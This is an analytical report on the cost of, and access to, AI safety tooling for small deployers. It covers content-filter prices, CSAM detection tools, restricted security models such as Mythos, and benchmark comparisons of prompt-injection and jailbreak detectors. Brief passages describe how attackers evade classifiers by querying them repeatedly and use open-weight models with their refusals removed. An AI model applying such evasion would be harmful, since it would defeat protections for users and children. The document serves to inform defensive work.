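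On Google's service, the same company would have only the filters that customers cannot turn off. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists CSAM and sensitive personal information among the content these filters block. When the adjustable filters are off, Google returns no scores, so the developer can't see what they would have caught. Another setting returns scores without blocking anything, but not every customer can use it.

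Amazon's customers have to create a guardrail and choose its filters. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* tells developers to add a guardrail to each request, or attach one to an agent so that all its conversations inherit it. These guardrails check only the model's input, so a developer who also wants to check the answers has to call the classifier separately.

For a small deployer, having a filter on by default probably matters more than saving a few dollars, because it takes no work to set up. But it can cause work later. Rehman, a customer writing on Microsoft's support forum, reported that a live bot could not process valid customer information and that some emails and text messages went out without the right details. A Microsoft moderator blamed the default filters, which can block legitimate messages at their medium setting.

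### The filter's share of the bill

Whether $450 a month is a lot depends partly on what the developer already spends on the application's model. Suppose each exchange sends the model 500 tokens, including the developer's instructions and some earlier conversation, and the model returns 375 tokens. The table uses prices from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, Mistral and AWS.

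| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Model bill for 1 million exchanges | $450 filter as a share of the model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 / $20.00 | $9,500 | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (introductory price) | $0.75 / $3.75 | $1,781 | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $0.25 / $1.50 | $688 | 65% |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $300 | 150% |
| Gemma 3 4B, hosted by Amazon | $0.04 / $0.08 | $50 | 900% |

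The filter is a minor expense for a company that uses an expensive model, but it would multiply the bill by ten for one that chose the cheapest model because money was tight. A free endpoint makes the most difference to the second company. The figures exclude any reasoning a model does before it answers, which Google bills as output. Including it would reduce the filter's share of the bill.

### Running a classifier on rented hardware

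An open-weight classifier has no fee per message, but the developer needs hardware to run it. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced one that runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 16 gigabytes of memory. The developer writes a policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence, and the classifier returns a score in a single step, without the written reasoning that makes gpt-oss-safeguard slower. A company that already owns a suitable GPU pays only for electricity and upkeep.

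A company that rents a GPU pays for time, however few messages arrive. Amazon's filter costs $450 for a million exchanges. If a company handles that many in a 30-day month, which has 720 hours, renting a GPU is cheaper only if it costs less than 62.5 cents an hour.

Amazon's own service for hosting customers' models costs far more than that. AWS charges $0.05718 a minute for each unit of capacity, and its example, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, needs two units. A classifier of that size would cost $6.86 an hour, or about $4,940 a month. A smaller classifier might need only one unit. Renting a bare GPU may also be cheaper, but then the deployer has to install and maintain the software.

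Amazon bills in five-minute blocks and stops charging when no messages arrive. This saves money for an application that is idle overnight, but a single message during an otherwise idle period still costs 57 cents. The content filter would check the same exchange for less than a twentieth of a cent. The first user after a pause may also have to wait tens of seconds while the model starts.

Paying someone else to host an open-weight classifier avoids these problems. Amazon offers the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model at $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. Suppose the developer's policy is 500 tokens long and the model writes 200 tokens of reasoning for each check. Checking both the question and the answer in a million exchanges would cost about $180. This is less than half the price of Amazon's standard filter, and the developer can write its own policy. Each check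 includes the whole policy, so a 2,000-token policy would raise the bill to about $390.

### Work that is not on the price list

A developer has to connect the classifier to the application. Mozilla.ai's *Bedrock Guardrails*, the manual for a free library that lets developers call many guardrails in the same way, describes the steps for Amazon's filters. The developer sets up the guardrail in Amazon's console, then gives the program the guardrail's identifier and the account's credentials. The library treats text as a user's message by default, so checking answers requires a second configuration.

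The developer then has to choose thresholds. Mistral's classifier has a category for messages that seek detailed or tailored legal advice, which describes much of what tenants ask a chatbot about evictions. If the developer leaves that category on, the guardrail could block the questions the chatbot is meant to answer. Mistral lets developers disable a category by setting its threshold to 1, but they have to know that this category needs disabling.

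Thresholds also need upkeep. OpenAI and Mistral both warn that their classifiers will change and that custom settings may need recalibration. Lee, a customer on Microsoft's support forum, described a change in how the filter rated content and asked whether it was an improvement or a loss of sensitivity, and whether Microsoft kept a log of such changes. Google Cloud avoids part of this problem by keeping the filter the same for each released version of a model, so a deployer needs to retest only when it switches versions.

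The hours and wages in this example are invented. Integration takes 40 hours, upkeep takes four hours a month, and a developer costs $75 an hour. With the integration cost spread over a year, staff time costs $550 a month. The table shows the total cost per 1,000 exchanges, assuming the rented classifier runs all month and can handle the traffic.

| Exchanges a month | Free endpoint | Amazon content filter | 8-billion-parameter classifier on Amazon's hosting |
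|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $55.00 | $55.45 | $549 |
| 100,000 | $5.50 | $5.95 | $55 |
| 1 million | $0.55 | $1.00 | $5.49 |
| 10 million | $0.06 | $0.51 | $0.55 |

Choosing the free endpoint over Amazon's filter saves less than 1 percent at 10,000 exchanges a month and almost 90 percent at 10 million. Free classifiers therefore save the most money for large deployers, if their usage tier is high enough. Small deployers' main cost is staff time, which is fixed, much like the cost of safety data in Tsoy's model. With Amazon's filter, the smallest deployer in the table pays about 110 times as much per exchange as the largest.

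The work of reviewing blocked messages grows with traffic. At the lower of the two thresholds tried earlier, the tenants' chatbot blocks 290 messages a month, and reviewing them takes almost ten hours. At $25 an hour, that costs $242, more than 50 times the $4.55 for the filter. With the same error rates, a million messages a month would produce about 28,700 blocks, enough to occupy six full-time reviewers. A deployer could instead review a sample of the blocked messages, or none, but then more of the wrongly blocked users would get no help.

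Checking also makes users wait, which doesn't appear on the bill. If a model writes 75 tokens a second, a 375-token answer takes five seconds. Users can normally start reading almost at once, but if the application checks the whole answer first, they have to wait those five seconds plus the time the check takes. The input check can run while the model is working, which hides its delay, but the company then pays for answers it may throw away.

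### Evaluation and red teaming

Running an evaluation suite costs little if software does the scoring. Asking Gemini 4 Argon 500 questions would cost under $5 at the lengths assumed above. AWS charges nothing extra for scores computed by a fixed formula, and only the usual token prices for scores from another model.

Human judgement costs much more. Amazon charges $0.21 for each answer that a person rates, or $105 for 500 answers, and the customer has to supply the people. Paying them $25 an hour to spend two minutes on each answer adds $417.

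None of the five suppliers' price lists includes a fee for human red teaming, so any estimate depends on assumptions about labour. Two specialists working for a week at $150 an hour would cost $12,000, enough to pay for Amazon's content filter on almost 27 million exchanges. The tenants' chatbot handles about 121,000 exchanges a year, so one test a year would add about 10 cents to the cost of each. For a deployer with 10 million exchanges a month, it would add a hundredth of a cent. Professional red teaming is therefore much more likely than a text classifier to be unaffordable for a small deployer, even if the real fee is half the assumed one.

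### Falling prices

Some classifiers used to be much more expensive. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced price cuts of 80 percent for content filters and 85 percent for topic filters, both to $0.15 per 1,000 text units from 1 December 2024. The old prices were therefore $0.75 and $1.00. The cost of using both filters on a million exchanges fell from $5,250 to $900, and the monthly bill for the tenants' chatbot would have fallen from $53 to $9. The announcement has no usage figures, so it doesn't show whether more applications had filters afterwards.

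Other suppliers also cut prices. *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023) lists a launch price of $0.75 per 1,000 records, about twice Microsoft's current rate. Mistral charged $0.10 per million tokens for its first moderation model (Mistral, 2024) and made the successor free (Mistral, 2026).

Newer models can also be much cheaper than older ones of similar size. AWS still lists Llama 2 Chat, which has 13 billion parameters, at $0.75 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens, or $750 for a million exchanges. The newer Gemma 3 12B costs $0.09 and $0.29, or about $154 for the same number of exchanges.

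Amazon's main filter price was still $0.15 in August 2026, 20 months after the cut. If models keep getting cheaper while the filter's price stays the same, the filter will make up a growing share of the bill. At $450, the filter costs 60 percent as much as Llama 2 Chat but almost three times as much as Gemma 3 12B. Free and open-weight classifiers should put pressure on that price, and the hosted version of gpt-oss-safeguard already costs less, at $180.

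A given model's price can also rise. Google Cloud will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, when the introductory offer ends. Cheaper models do not guarantee safer applications, because attackers can use them too.

The price of ordinary text checks is already a small barrier for most small deployers, and it is probably shrinking. Staff time is a larger barrier, and cheaper models reduce it only if they can do some of the work. Gemini 3.8 Flash could review the 290 blocked messages from the tenants' chatbot for about 54 cents, assuming 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per message, while review by a person would cost $242. Someone would still have to check whether the model's decisions were good.

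## Who is allowed to use restricted tools

Suppliers restrict access to tools that detect child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and to language models that excel at finding security flaws in software. Falling prices don't help a developer whom the supplier turns away. Approval can be free, but a small deployer has to qualify and may need to do costly preparation first.

### Matching known images

If the company lets tenants send its chatbot photographs of broken boilers, someone can also send it CSAM. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) warns that any organisation that accepts images, or lets people generate them with AI, will eventually have to deal with CSAM.

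The older method of detection is *hash matching*. A hash is a string of digits that a program computes from a file to identify it. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. CSAM tools use *perceptual* hashes, which change only a little when someone resizes or compresses an image, so the tools can still recognise it.

A simple perceptual hashing program could shrink a picture to a 16-by-16 grid, then write 1 for each square lighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, giving 256 digits. A compressed copy might differ from the original in five digits, while an unrelated picture would differ in about half. If the program treats up to 30 differences as a match, it catches the copy and ignores the unrelated picture.

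The developer needs both the hashing software and a list of hashes of known CSAM. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, notes that some services supply only one. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hotline, keeps such lists. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline, offers a matching service. Because a list contains only hashes, a company can check its users' uploads without holding a collection of illegal images.

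Hash matching can't recognise an image that nobody has catalogued, such as one a model has just generated. For uncatalogued images, a deployer needs a classifier that estimates from the image's content how likely it is to show abuse.

### Why suppliers ask for approval

Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing CSAM is a crime in most of the world and that each viewing victimises the child again. A small developer therefore can't test a CSAM classifier as it would any other, by collecting a few hundred examples and checking their scores. Even a company that wants to prevent abuse may worry about breaking the law. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks US states for a legal safe harbour for good-faith prevention work.

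Unlimited access would also help offenders. Someone who could query a classifier freely could keep altering an image until its score fell below the threshold, and someone with a hash list could check which images the list would miss.

OpenAI's free moderation endpoint doesn't replace the restricted tools. OpenAI tells developers not to submit known or suspected CSAM to it, and the endpoint's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text.

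Text classifiers are much easier to share because a developer can train one without possessing any illegal images. *Qwen3-CSAM-Guard-0.6b-v1*, published by a developer under the name urtho, is a small multilingual classifier that anyone can download. It flags prompts that ask for CSAM before they reach an image generator. This could protect a small image-generation service, but it would not detect an illegal photograph uploaded to the tenants' chatbot.

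A small deployer has several possible ways to get tools for images and videos. The table is based on OpenAI's guide and WeProtect Global Alliance's *A vital new resource in the fight against child sexual abuse material*, which describes Google's free tools.

| Tool | What it finds | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| PDQ, from Meta | Known images, if the developer also has a hash list | Anyone can download the software; the list needs a separate arrangement |
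| PhotoDNA, through the Tech Coalition | Known images, if the developer also has a hash list | Eligible companies in the free Pathways programme |
| Image Intercept, from the IWF | Known images | Eligible small businesses and start-ups |
| CSAI Match, from YouTube | Known videos | Qualifying partners, free |
| Content Safety API, from Google | New images and videos | Qualifying partners, free |
| OpenAI's image classifier | New images | Approved organisations, free |

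The Tech Coalition, an industry group for child safety, offers a route to PhotoDNA, so a small company doesn't have to negotiate with Microsoft alone. Image Intercept is probably the easiest place to start, because OpenAI's guide describes it as needing minimal technical expertise.

Some deployers get one check without applying for it. In a letter that US Senator Jeanne Shaheen published, OpenAI wrote that it compares all image uploads across all its products with hashes from NCMEC's Take It Down service. Young people can use that service to report sexual images of themselves. Only customers who meet strict requirements can be exempt from the check. Photographs that the tenants' chatbot sends to an OpenAI model are checked this way, but photographs it processes with an open-weight model on its own machine are not.

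### OpenAI's classifier and its results

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the image classifier on 16 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it is the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for whether suspected CSAM may be AI-generated. That signal can help reviewers decide which cases to review first, since a photograph may show a child who is still in danger. NCMEC helped design and test the classifier and gave OpenAI controlled access to material from past cases, which a small developer would have had great difficulty obtaining.

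OpenAI compared the new classifier with its existing tool on images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48 percent fewer images while finding roughly as many abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to show abuse. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and find the same 200. The abusive share would rise from 20 to 38 percent, and reviewers would have 320 false alarms to look at instead of 800.

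The 48% cut in human reviews means less work for the people who look at the images, but the comparison doesn't show how many abusive images both tools missed. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) also cautions that the result may not hold on other services, whose users upload different pictures.

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and their results measure different things. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. That figure excludes less confident flags and anything the classifier missed. The video service invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but a ban depends on the company's own rules as well as on the picture. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings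 or animations that sexualise children, but this detection rate covers only that kind of image.

OpenAI (2026) published the classifier with a *model card*, a document that describes how a model works, how its makers tested it and where it performs badly. The card gives results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the main signal flagged about 61.3 percent of the CSAM images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. A deployer could lower the threshold to catch more CSAM, but would get more false alarms. ROOST adds that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video.

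Rodriguez and colleagues still welcome the model card, because other suppliers publish nothing comparable and their classifiers may be no better. One of the writers, François, works for ROOST, which helped OpenAI launch the tool, but the argument is sound. An earlier article in Tech Policy Press described safety engineers who couldn't find out how often a supplier's classifier missed AI-generated CSAM, or whether it worked as well on video as on still images. A large company might find out by testing the classifier on its own traffic and employing specialists to check the results, but a small deployer has to rely on what the supplier publishes.

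### From a test set to a small application

ROOST notes that the classifier's *precision*, the share of flagged images that really are CSAM, can be very different in live use than in tests, because test sets contain far more CSAM than ordinary traffic does. In this invented example, the classifier detects 85 percent of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand.

| | Abusive images | Harmless images | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
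|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 10 | 99.9% |
| Live service | 20 | 999,980 | 17 | 1,000 | 1.7% |

A deployer who read only the first row might ban every user whose image the classifier flagged. On the live service, nearly all of those users would be innocent, including some parents with pictures of their children at the beach. OpenAI therefore says that a score cannot establish that an image is abusive, and that an expert has to review it.

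If the tenants' chatbot received 10,000 pictures a month with the same mix, the classifier would raise about ten false flags a month and one correct flag every six months. Reviewing the flags would take minutes. It would be harder to be ready for the rare correct one, when a person with little practice has to recognise the material, avoid copying it unnecessarily and send a usable report.

### What applicants need, and how Coop supplies it

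To get OpenAI's classifier, an organisation has to apply and show that it can review flagged images and report CSAM to NCMEC. ROOST says other free classifiers for new CSAM have the same condition. The condition is reasonable, because finding CSAM helps nobody if the deployer then does nothing, but it means a company needs a review system before it can get the classifier.

Coop, ROOST's free review software, provides that system. Suppose a user uploads an image to an application that has connected Coop to the classifier. Coop can first compare the image with hashes of known CSAM. If there is no match, the classifier gives the image a score, and if the score is high, a rule written by the deployer puts the image in a queue. A reviewer decides whether the image is CSAM and records the decision. If it is, the reviewer reports it to NCMEC through Coop, and the deployer can ban the account. A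 user who thinks the decision was wrong can appeal.

A good report needs more than the image. OpenAI's guide recommends including details such as IP addresses and device identifiers, which help police find the suspect. It also says developers should register with NCMEC or their local hotline in advance and link every upload to a user. A developer whose application accepts anonymous pictures and keeps no logs could install Coop and still have little useful to report.

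ROOST says that Coop is the only free tool that offers both review and NCMEC reporting, and that it lets even a very small organisation handle every step from detection to reporting at no charge. The software is free, but the organisation still has to run it on its own server and find someone to look at the images. ROOST refers to trained reviewers, and OpenAI's guide recommends training and support for them because the work is distressing. WeProtect Global Alliance describes new free guidelines from Google that should help reviewers make consistent decisions. In a five-person company, the reviewer may well be the founder, who would need training even if the classifier flagged only ten images a month.

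Coop's built-in reports go to NCMEC. Reporting duties vary by country, so a company in Germany or Brazil would have to check whether it also needs to report to a hotline in its own country.

### Who reports, and what the counts measure

ROOST argues that unequal access already affects reporting. It says, without giving figures, that a small group of companies files the overwhelming majority of reports to child safety hotlines, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing. Even if this is right, a lack of tools is only one possible cause, since large companies also have more users and some small providers may have little CSAM to find.

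OpenAI's reports show how poorly such counts measure abuse. Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* gives the number of reports OpenAI sent to NCMEC's CyberTipline.

| | First half of 2024 | First half of 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 947 | 75,027 | 79-fold |
| Pieces of content | 3,252 | 74,559 | 23-fold |

Reports grew more than three times as fast as the content they described, because the average report covered 3.4 pieces of content in 2024 and only one in 2025. Neither number measures how much abuse took place. OpenAI had more users and more products that accepted images, and more thorough checks also find more abuse. By September 2025, OpenAI was checking uploads with a classifier from Thorn, a child safety nonprofit, as well as with hashes, and was reporting requests for CSAM along with uploads.

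ROOST expects the same effect among small companies. If a thousand of them install detection tools next year, reports may rise even if the amount of abuse stays the same. A small deployer may have filed no reports because it had no CSAM or because it never checked for it.

### Project Glasswing

A CSAM classifier would be of limited use to a criminal, but a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker, because it locates the same faulty code that a developer needs to fix. This affects small AI deployers because their applications are also ordinary software. The tenants' chatbot has a login page, a database and dozens of components that other people wrote, and a flaw in any of them could expose tenants' personal details even if the model never gives a bad answer.

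In early April 2026, Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, decided to give chosen defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview first. Through Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations used the model to search their own code. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

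Anthropic chose partners according to how much damage an attack on them could do. For most, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This rule makes sense if access is scarce, but it gives a five-person company very low priority. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. If the number were 200,000, the first 200 partners would be 0.1 percent of them.

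Small companies can still benefit from the partners' work. Many of the new partners maintain software that others build on, and when they fix a flaw in a widely used component, everyone who installs the update is safer. This is close to what Varian calls the best-shot case, where one party's effort protects everyone. The benefit doesn't extend to code that a small company wrote itself, which no partner has any reason to examine.

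### Applying for access

A second route, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, opened in mid-April. It relaxes some of Claude's safeguards for approved users doing security work. Reclaim Security, a participating company, says the program is free and that approval lifts only Claude's default block on work that could help attackers or defenders, such as analysing how someone could exploit a flaw. According to the company, Claude still blocks some requests for everyone, such as help with ransomware or mass data theft.

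AppSec Santa (2026), an application security site, reports that on 30 April OpenAI similarly limited its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders under an existing scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

Anthropic's program now has three tiers, Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Defense Access covers uses such as incident response, malware analysis and checking whether reported flaws are real. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission. Every tier includes recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, among them Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. In April, only Glasswing partners could use a Mythos model, so small defenders now have much better access.

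Suppose the tenants' company wants to test its own product. Anthropic asks for one application per organisation, after which an administrator chooses the employees who get access. The company has to supply:

- details of the organisation and of the person applying, for an identity check
- a description of its security work, which here might be tests of the chatbot's login page and database
- a statement that it has the security controls its chosen tier requires.

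The last item may be the hardest. An organisation below Nather's security poverty line needs help because it lacks such controls, so the company that most needs a test may be unable to apply for it truthfully. CSAM detection has a similar problem, since an applicant must already be able to handle what the tool finds.

The company also needs to choose the right tier. Defense Access should be enough to check whether a reported flaw is real, but the company probably needs Red Team Access if it wants Claude to attack the running application as a real attacker would. Individuals currently qualify only for Defense Access, so a lone programmer can't get Red Team Access, even to attack their own application.

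As of July 2026, Anthropic aimed to decide within two business days. It also required data retention, which means keeping a record of what approved users do. Organisations whose arrangement with Anthropic normally rules out retention can create a separate workspace for security work. AppSec Santa describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. This is only one case from early in the program, and a well-known researcher may be easier to verify than a new company with no security staff.

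In a September email, Anthropic (2026) told one applicant that users might still be blocked by a false positive after approval, and that they could use a form to ask its staff to review the block. This is a nuisance for a large security team, but a developer who has set aside one weekend for testing may give up.

Some security checks require none of this. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which uses Anthropic's public models to scan code and suggest repairs. A small developer who mainly wants a list of likely mistakes could start there.

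### The order of June 2026

Governments can withdraw access too. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), anyone could use Fable 5, but only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5. A few days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The government cited national security. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official who said the Commerce Department had sent the order.

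CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied. An ordinary subscription requires no proof of identity or nationality, and an identity check may not establish nationality. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

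Such checks would be a burden for a small deployer, which may know its users only by their email addresses. A verification scheme like Anthropic's selects applicants by what they do and whether they can keep the model secure. The order selected people by nationality, so it excluded a Canadian hospital's security team and would have let in an American criminal.

Anthropic has since changed the restriction on the Mythos line, and now offers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 to individuals and organisations that pass its checks. But a small company that had built its product or its security testing around Fable 5 lost access to the model within days of its release, and could only switch to another.

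### Should defenders get access first?

Supporters of restricted access point to the damage that one attacker could do. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, and a strong model can search thousands of programs in the time it takes a person to search one. Anthropic wrote in June that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other company had yet developed safeguards strong and precise enough to let everyone use such a model. Giving the model to defenders first lets them fix some flaws before attackers can use it.

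This head start disadvantages small defenders, who wait or fill in forms while attackers use whatever they can get, including stolen accounts and open-weight models with the refusals removed. In the weakest-target game of Grossklags and colleagues, attackers strike whoever has the least protection. If Glasswing makes banks and power companies harder to break into, some attackers may turn to smaller organisations that haven't had the same help.

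How much this matters depends on how the supplier chooses its users. In an invented example, 200,000 honest defenders and 200 attackers want the model, and a verification scheme approves 95 percent of the defenders and 10 percent of the attackers.

| Access rule | Defenders with access | Attackers with access |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked partners | 200 | 0 |
| Verified applicants | 190,000 | 20 |
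| Everyone | 200,000 | 200 |

Verification looks far better for small defenders than hand-picking, and it keeps out most attackers. But if 20 attackers could each use a very capable model to break into thousands of companies, a supplier might prefer to keep the list short until its safeguards improved. The figures also assume that every honest defender applies. If the forms deter half of the small defenders, the scheme will mostly serve organisations that already have security staff.

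Critics of restriction also argue that cheaper models, which anyone can use, find many of the same flaws. Anthropic based Claude Security on public models, which suggests that those models find at least some. If they find nearly all of them, small defenders lose little by waiting, but restriction also protects little, because attackers can use public models too. Both the protection and the loss to small defenders increase with the number of flaws that only the restricted model finds. The partners' 10,000 findings don't measure that number. A fair test would run both kinds of model on the same code and count the flaws that only one of them found.

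The head start is also temporary. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. A small company still waiting for approval when that happens will face better-equipped attackers without having had time to prepare.

### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

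A head start helps only if defenders use it to fix the flaws they find. Anthropic's June announcement gives the number of serious flaws partners found but not how many they fixed. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching them. The figure of 10,000 therefore shows how well the model finds flaws, but is little indication of how much safer the software became.

The first 50 partners averaged about 200 serious flaws each. If confirming and repairing a flaw took a programmer a full day, 20 programmers could fix all 200 in two weeks, but one programmer would need 200 working days. Anthropic estimates that the first comparable models might appear elsewhere after six months, when that one programmer would still have about 75 flaws left to fix. A small company's product would normally contain much less code and fewer flaws, but the company may have only one person who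 can repair them, and that person has other work.

Flaws in other people's components take even longer to fix. The finder has to tell the maintainer, who may be a volunteer, and then keep quiet until a fix is ready, because an early announcement would help attackers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out principles for handling flaws that the company finds in open-source software and in closed-source software it has permission to examine. Anthropic was also discussing with other organisations how to increase capacity for reviewing and patching open-source code. Even after the maintainer publishes a fix, the tenants' chatbot stays vulnerable until the company behind it installs the fix.

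Models can help repair flaws. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write repairs and check new code before release, and Claude Security suggests repairs to ordinary customers. For a company with one programmer, a model that produces ten good repairs would be more useful than a model that finds another hundred flaws.

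## Controlled tests of free and paid classifiers

A small company can download an ordinary text classifier, or send its text to a free hosted service, without anyone's approval. Whether a free classifier protects users as well as a paid one depends on how many harmful messages each catches and how many harmless ones each blocks. Several research groups have measured both by giving free and commercial products the same prompts.

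### Categories, policies and questions

Llama Guard, a family of free classifiers from Meta, sorts messages into fixed categories of harm. Each version is a fine-tuned language model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. Developers don't have to define harm themselves, but to change the definition they normally have to retrain the classifier on new examples.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer only has to edit the written policy. If a locked-out tenant asks how to open a door without a key, a fixed-category classifier might treat this as a question about burglary, while a policy could explicitly allow questions about the tenant's own home. If the verdict is wrong, the developer can read the model's reasoning to see why. *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j* (Eisele, 2026) also argues for policies, because a request that is fine in one application may be dangerous in another.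 In Eisele's guide, the programmer builds checks for inputs and outputs, runs the classifier locally and calibrates its thresholds with tests.

In tests of its own product, OpenAI found that both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard were better than the much larger GPT-5 at applying several policies at once. GPT-5 was slightly better on ToxicChat, a public set of real messages to a chatbot. To save time, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and applies its internal reasoning model only to the messages they flag. A small deployer who copied this arrangement would have to maintain two classifiers.

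TypeSafe AI released Jev, a *decision model*, in September 2026. It only answers questions that the developer has prepared, giving a probability for each possible answer, and writes no text. TypeSafe recommends four yes-or-no questions, about attempts to get around the model's rules, harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm, plus a rating of severity. Under its strict settings, messages go to a reviewer at a probability of 0.35 and are blocked at 0.70. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) lists rivals from Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI that appeared within weeks.

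| | Llama Guard 3 | gpt-oss-safeguard | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Meta's categories | A policy the developer writes | Questions the developer writes |
| Hardware | About 16 GB of GPU memory | About 16 GB for the smaller version | None, because TypeSafe runs it |
| Delay | 1 to 1.5 seconds | Usually longer, since it writes out its reasoning | 0.7 seconds |
| Skill | Installing it | Installing it, then writing and testing a policy | Writing questions and choosing thresholds |

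The memory figure for Llama Guard 3 assumes two bytes for each of its 8 billion parameters. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) measured the delay for a Llama Guard model, and *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured Jev's. Both delays would vary with message length, and Llama Guard's would also depend on the deployer's hardware.

### The 2025 comparisons

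Palit and Woods (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*, compared free and commercial products meant mainly to stop users from overriding an application's instructions. Both researchers work at the University of Edinburgh and do not sell such products. They found 13 products, nine proprietary and four open-source, but could test only seven because most proprietary suppliers did not take part. Their 500 prompts, 379 malicious and 121 harmless, targeted four imaginary applications, including a translator and a personal finance assistant. They tested each prompt alone, then again with the application's instructions placed before it.

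| Product | Free or commercial | Detection / false positives, prompt alone | Detection / false positives, with instructions | Delay, prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Commercial | 50% / 6% | 71% / 14% | 0.07 s |
| Azure Prompt Shield | Commercial | 36% / 7% | 48% / 7% | 0.35 s |
| Calypso AI Moderator | Commercial | 30% / 8% | 32% / 10% | 0.25 s |
| LLM Guard | Free | 60% / 12% | 56% / 36% | 1.6 s |
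| Vigil | Free | 52% / 9% | 42% / 4% | 2.9 s |
| LangKit similarity scanner | Free | 22% / 10% | 45% / 15% | 0.04 s |
| Rebuff | Free | 84% / 68% | Timed out | 29 s |

On the prompts alone, Vigil caught about as many attacks as Lakera Guard, the best commercial product, but it took about 45 times as long and wrongly flagged 11 harmless prompts, compared with Lakera Guard's 7. With the instructions added, Lakera Guard detected far more attacks than any free product. But both free and commercial products ranged from fairly good to poor, so a deployer who paid for a product could have done worse than one who downloaded LLM Guard for free.

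The free products also took more work. Palit and Woods ran into outdated documentation and obsolete code, and Rebuff needed a paid database service. A company with a security engineer could handle these problems, but a lone programmer might give up or install the product incorrectly.

Kuamr and colleagues tested a wider range of classifiers. All of them work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products in the comparison. They report F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with precision and reach 1 for a perfect classifier. On WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts meant to get past safeguards, the results were:

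| Product | F1 score | Cost to the deployer |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.917 | Free software, but this test paired it with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
| Enkrypt AI | 0.843 | Commercial |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.785 | Commercial |
| Llama Guard | 0.636 | Free download |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 0.608 | Free hosted service |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.162 | Commercial |

The result for NeMo Guardrails is more convincing than most because it goes against the company's own interest. Enkrypt's product got a perfect score on a set of very long prompts, where no other product scored above 0.84. It may be better at handling such prompts, but the score is weak evidence of this because Enkrypt put the test set together itself.

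The scores also depend on how readily a product flags prompts. Amazon's guardrail scored 0.112 on a collection of ready-made chatbot instructions. If every prompt in that collection is harmless, this score means it wrongly flagged about 94 percent of them. Azure's filter scored 0.995 on the same prompts but 0.010 on one of the harmful sets. A developer could probably reduce either problem by changing the settings, but would first need to find it through testing.

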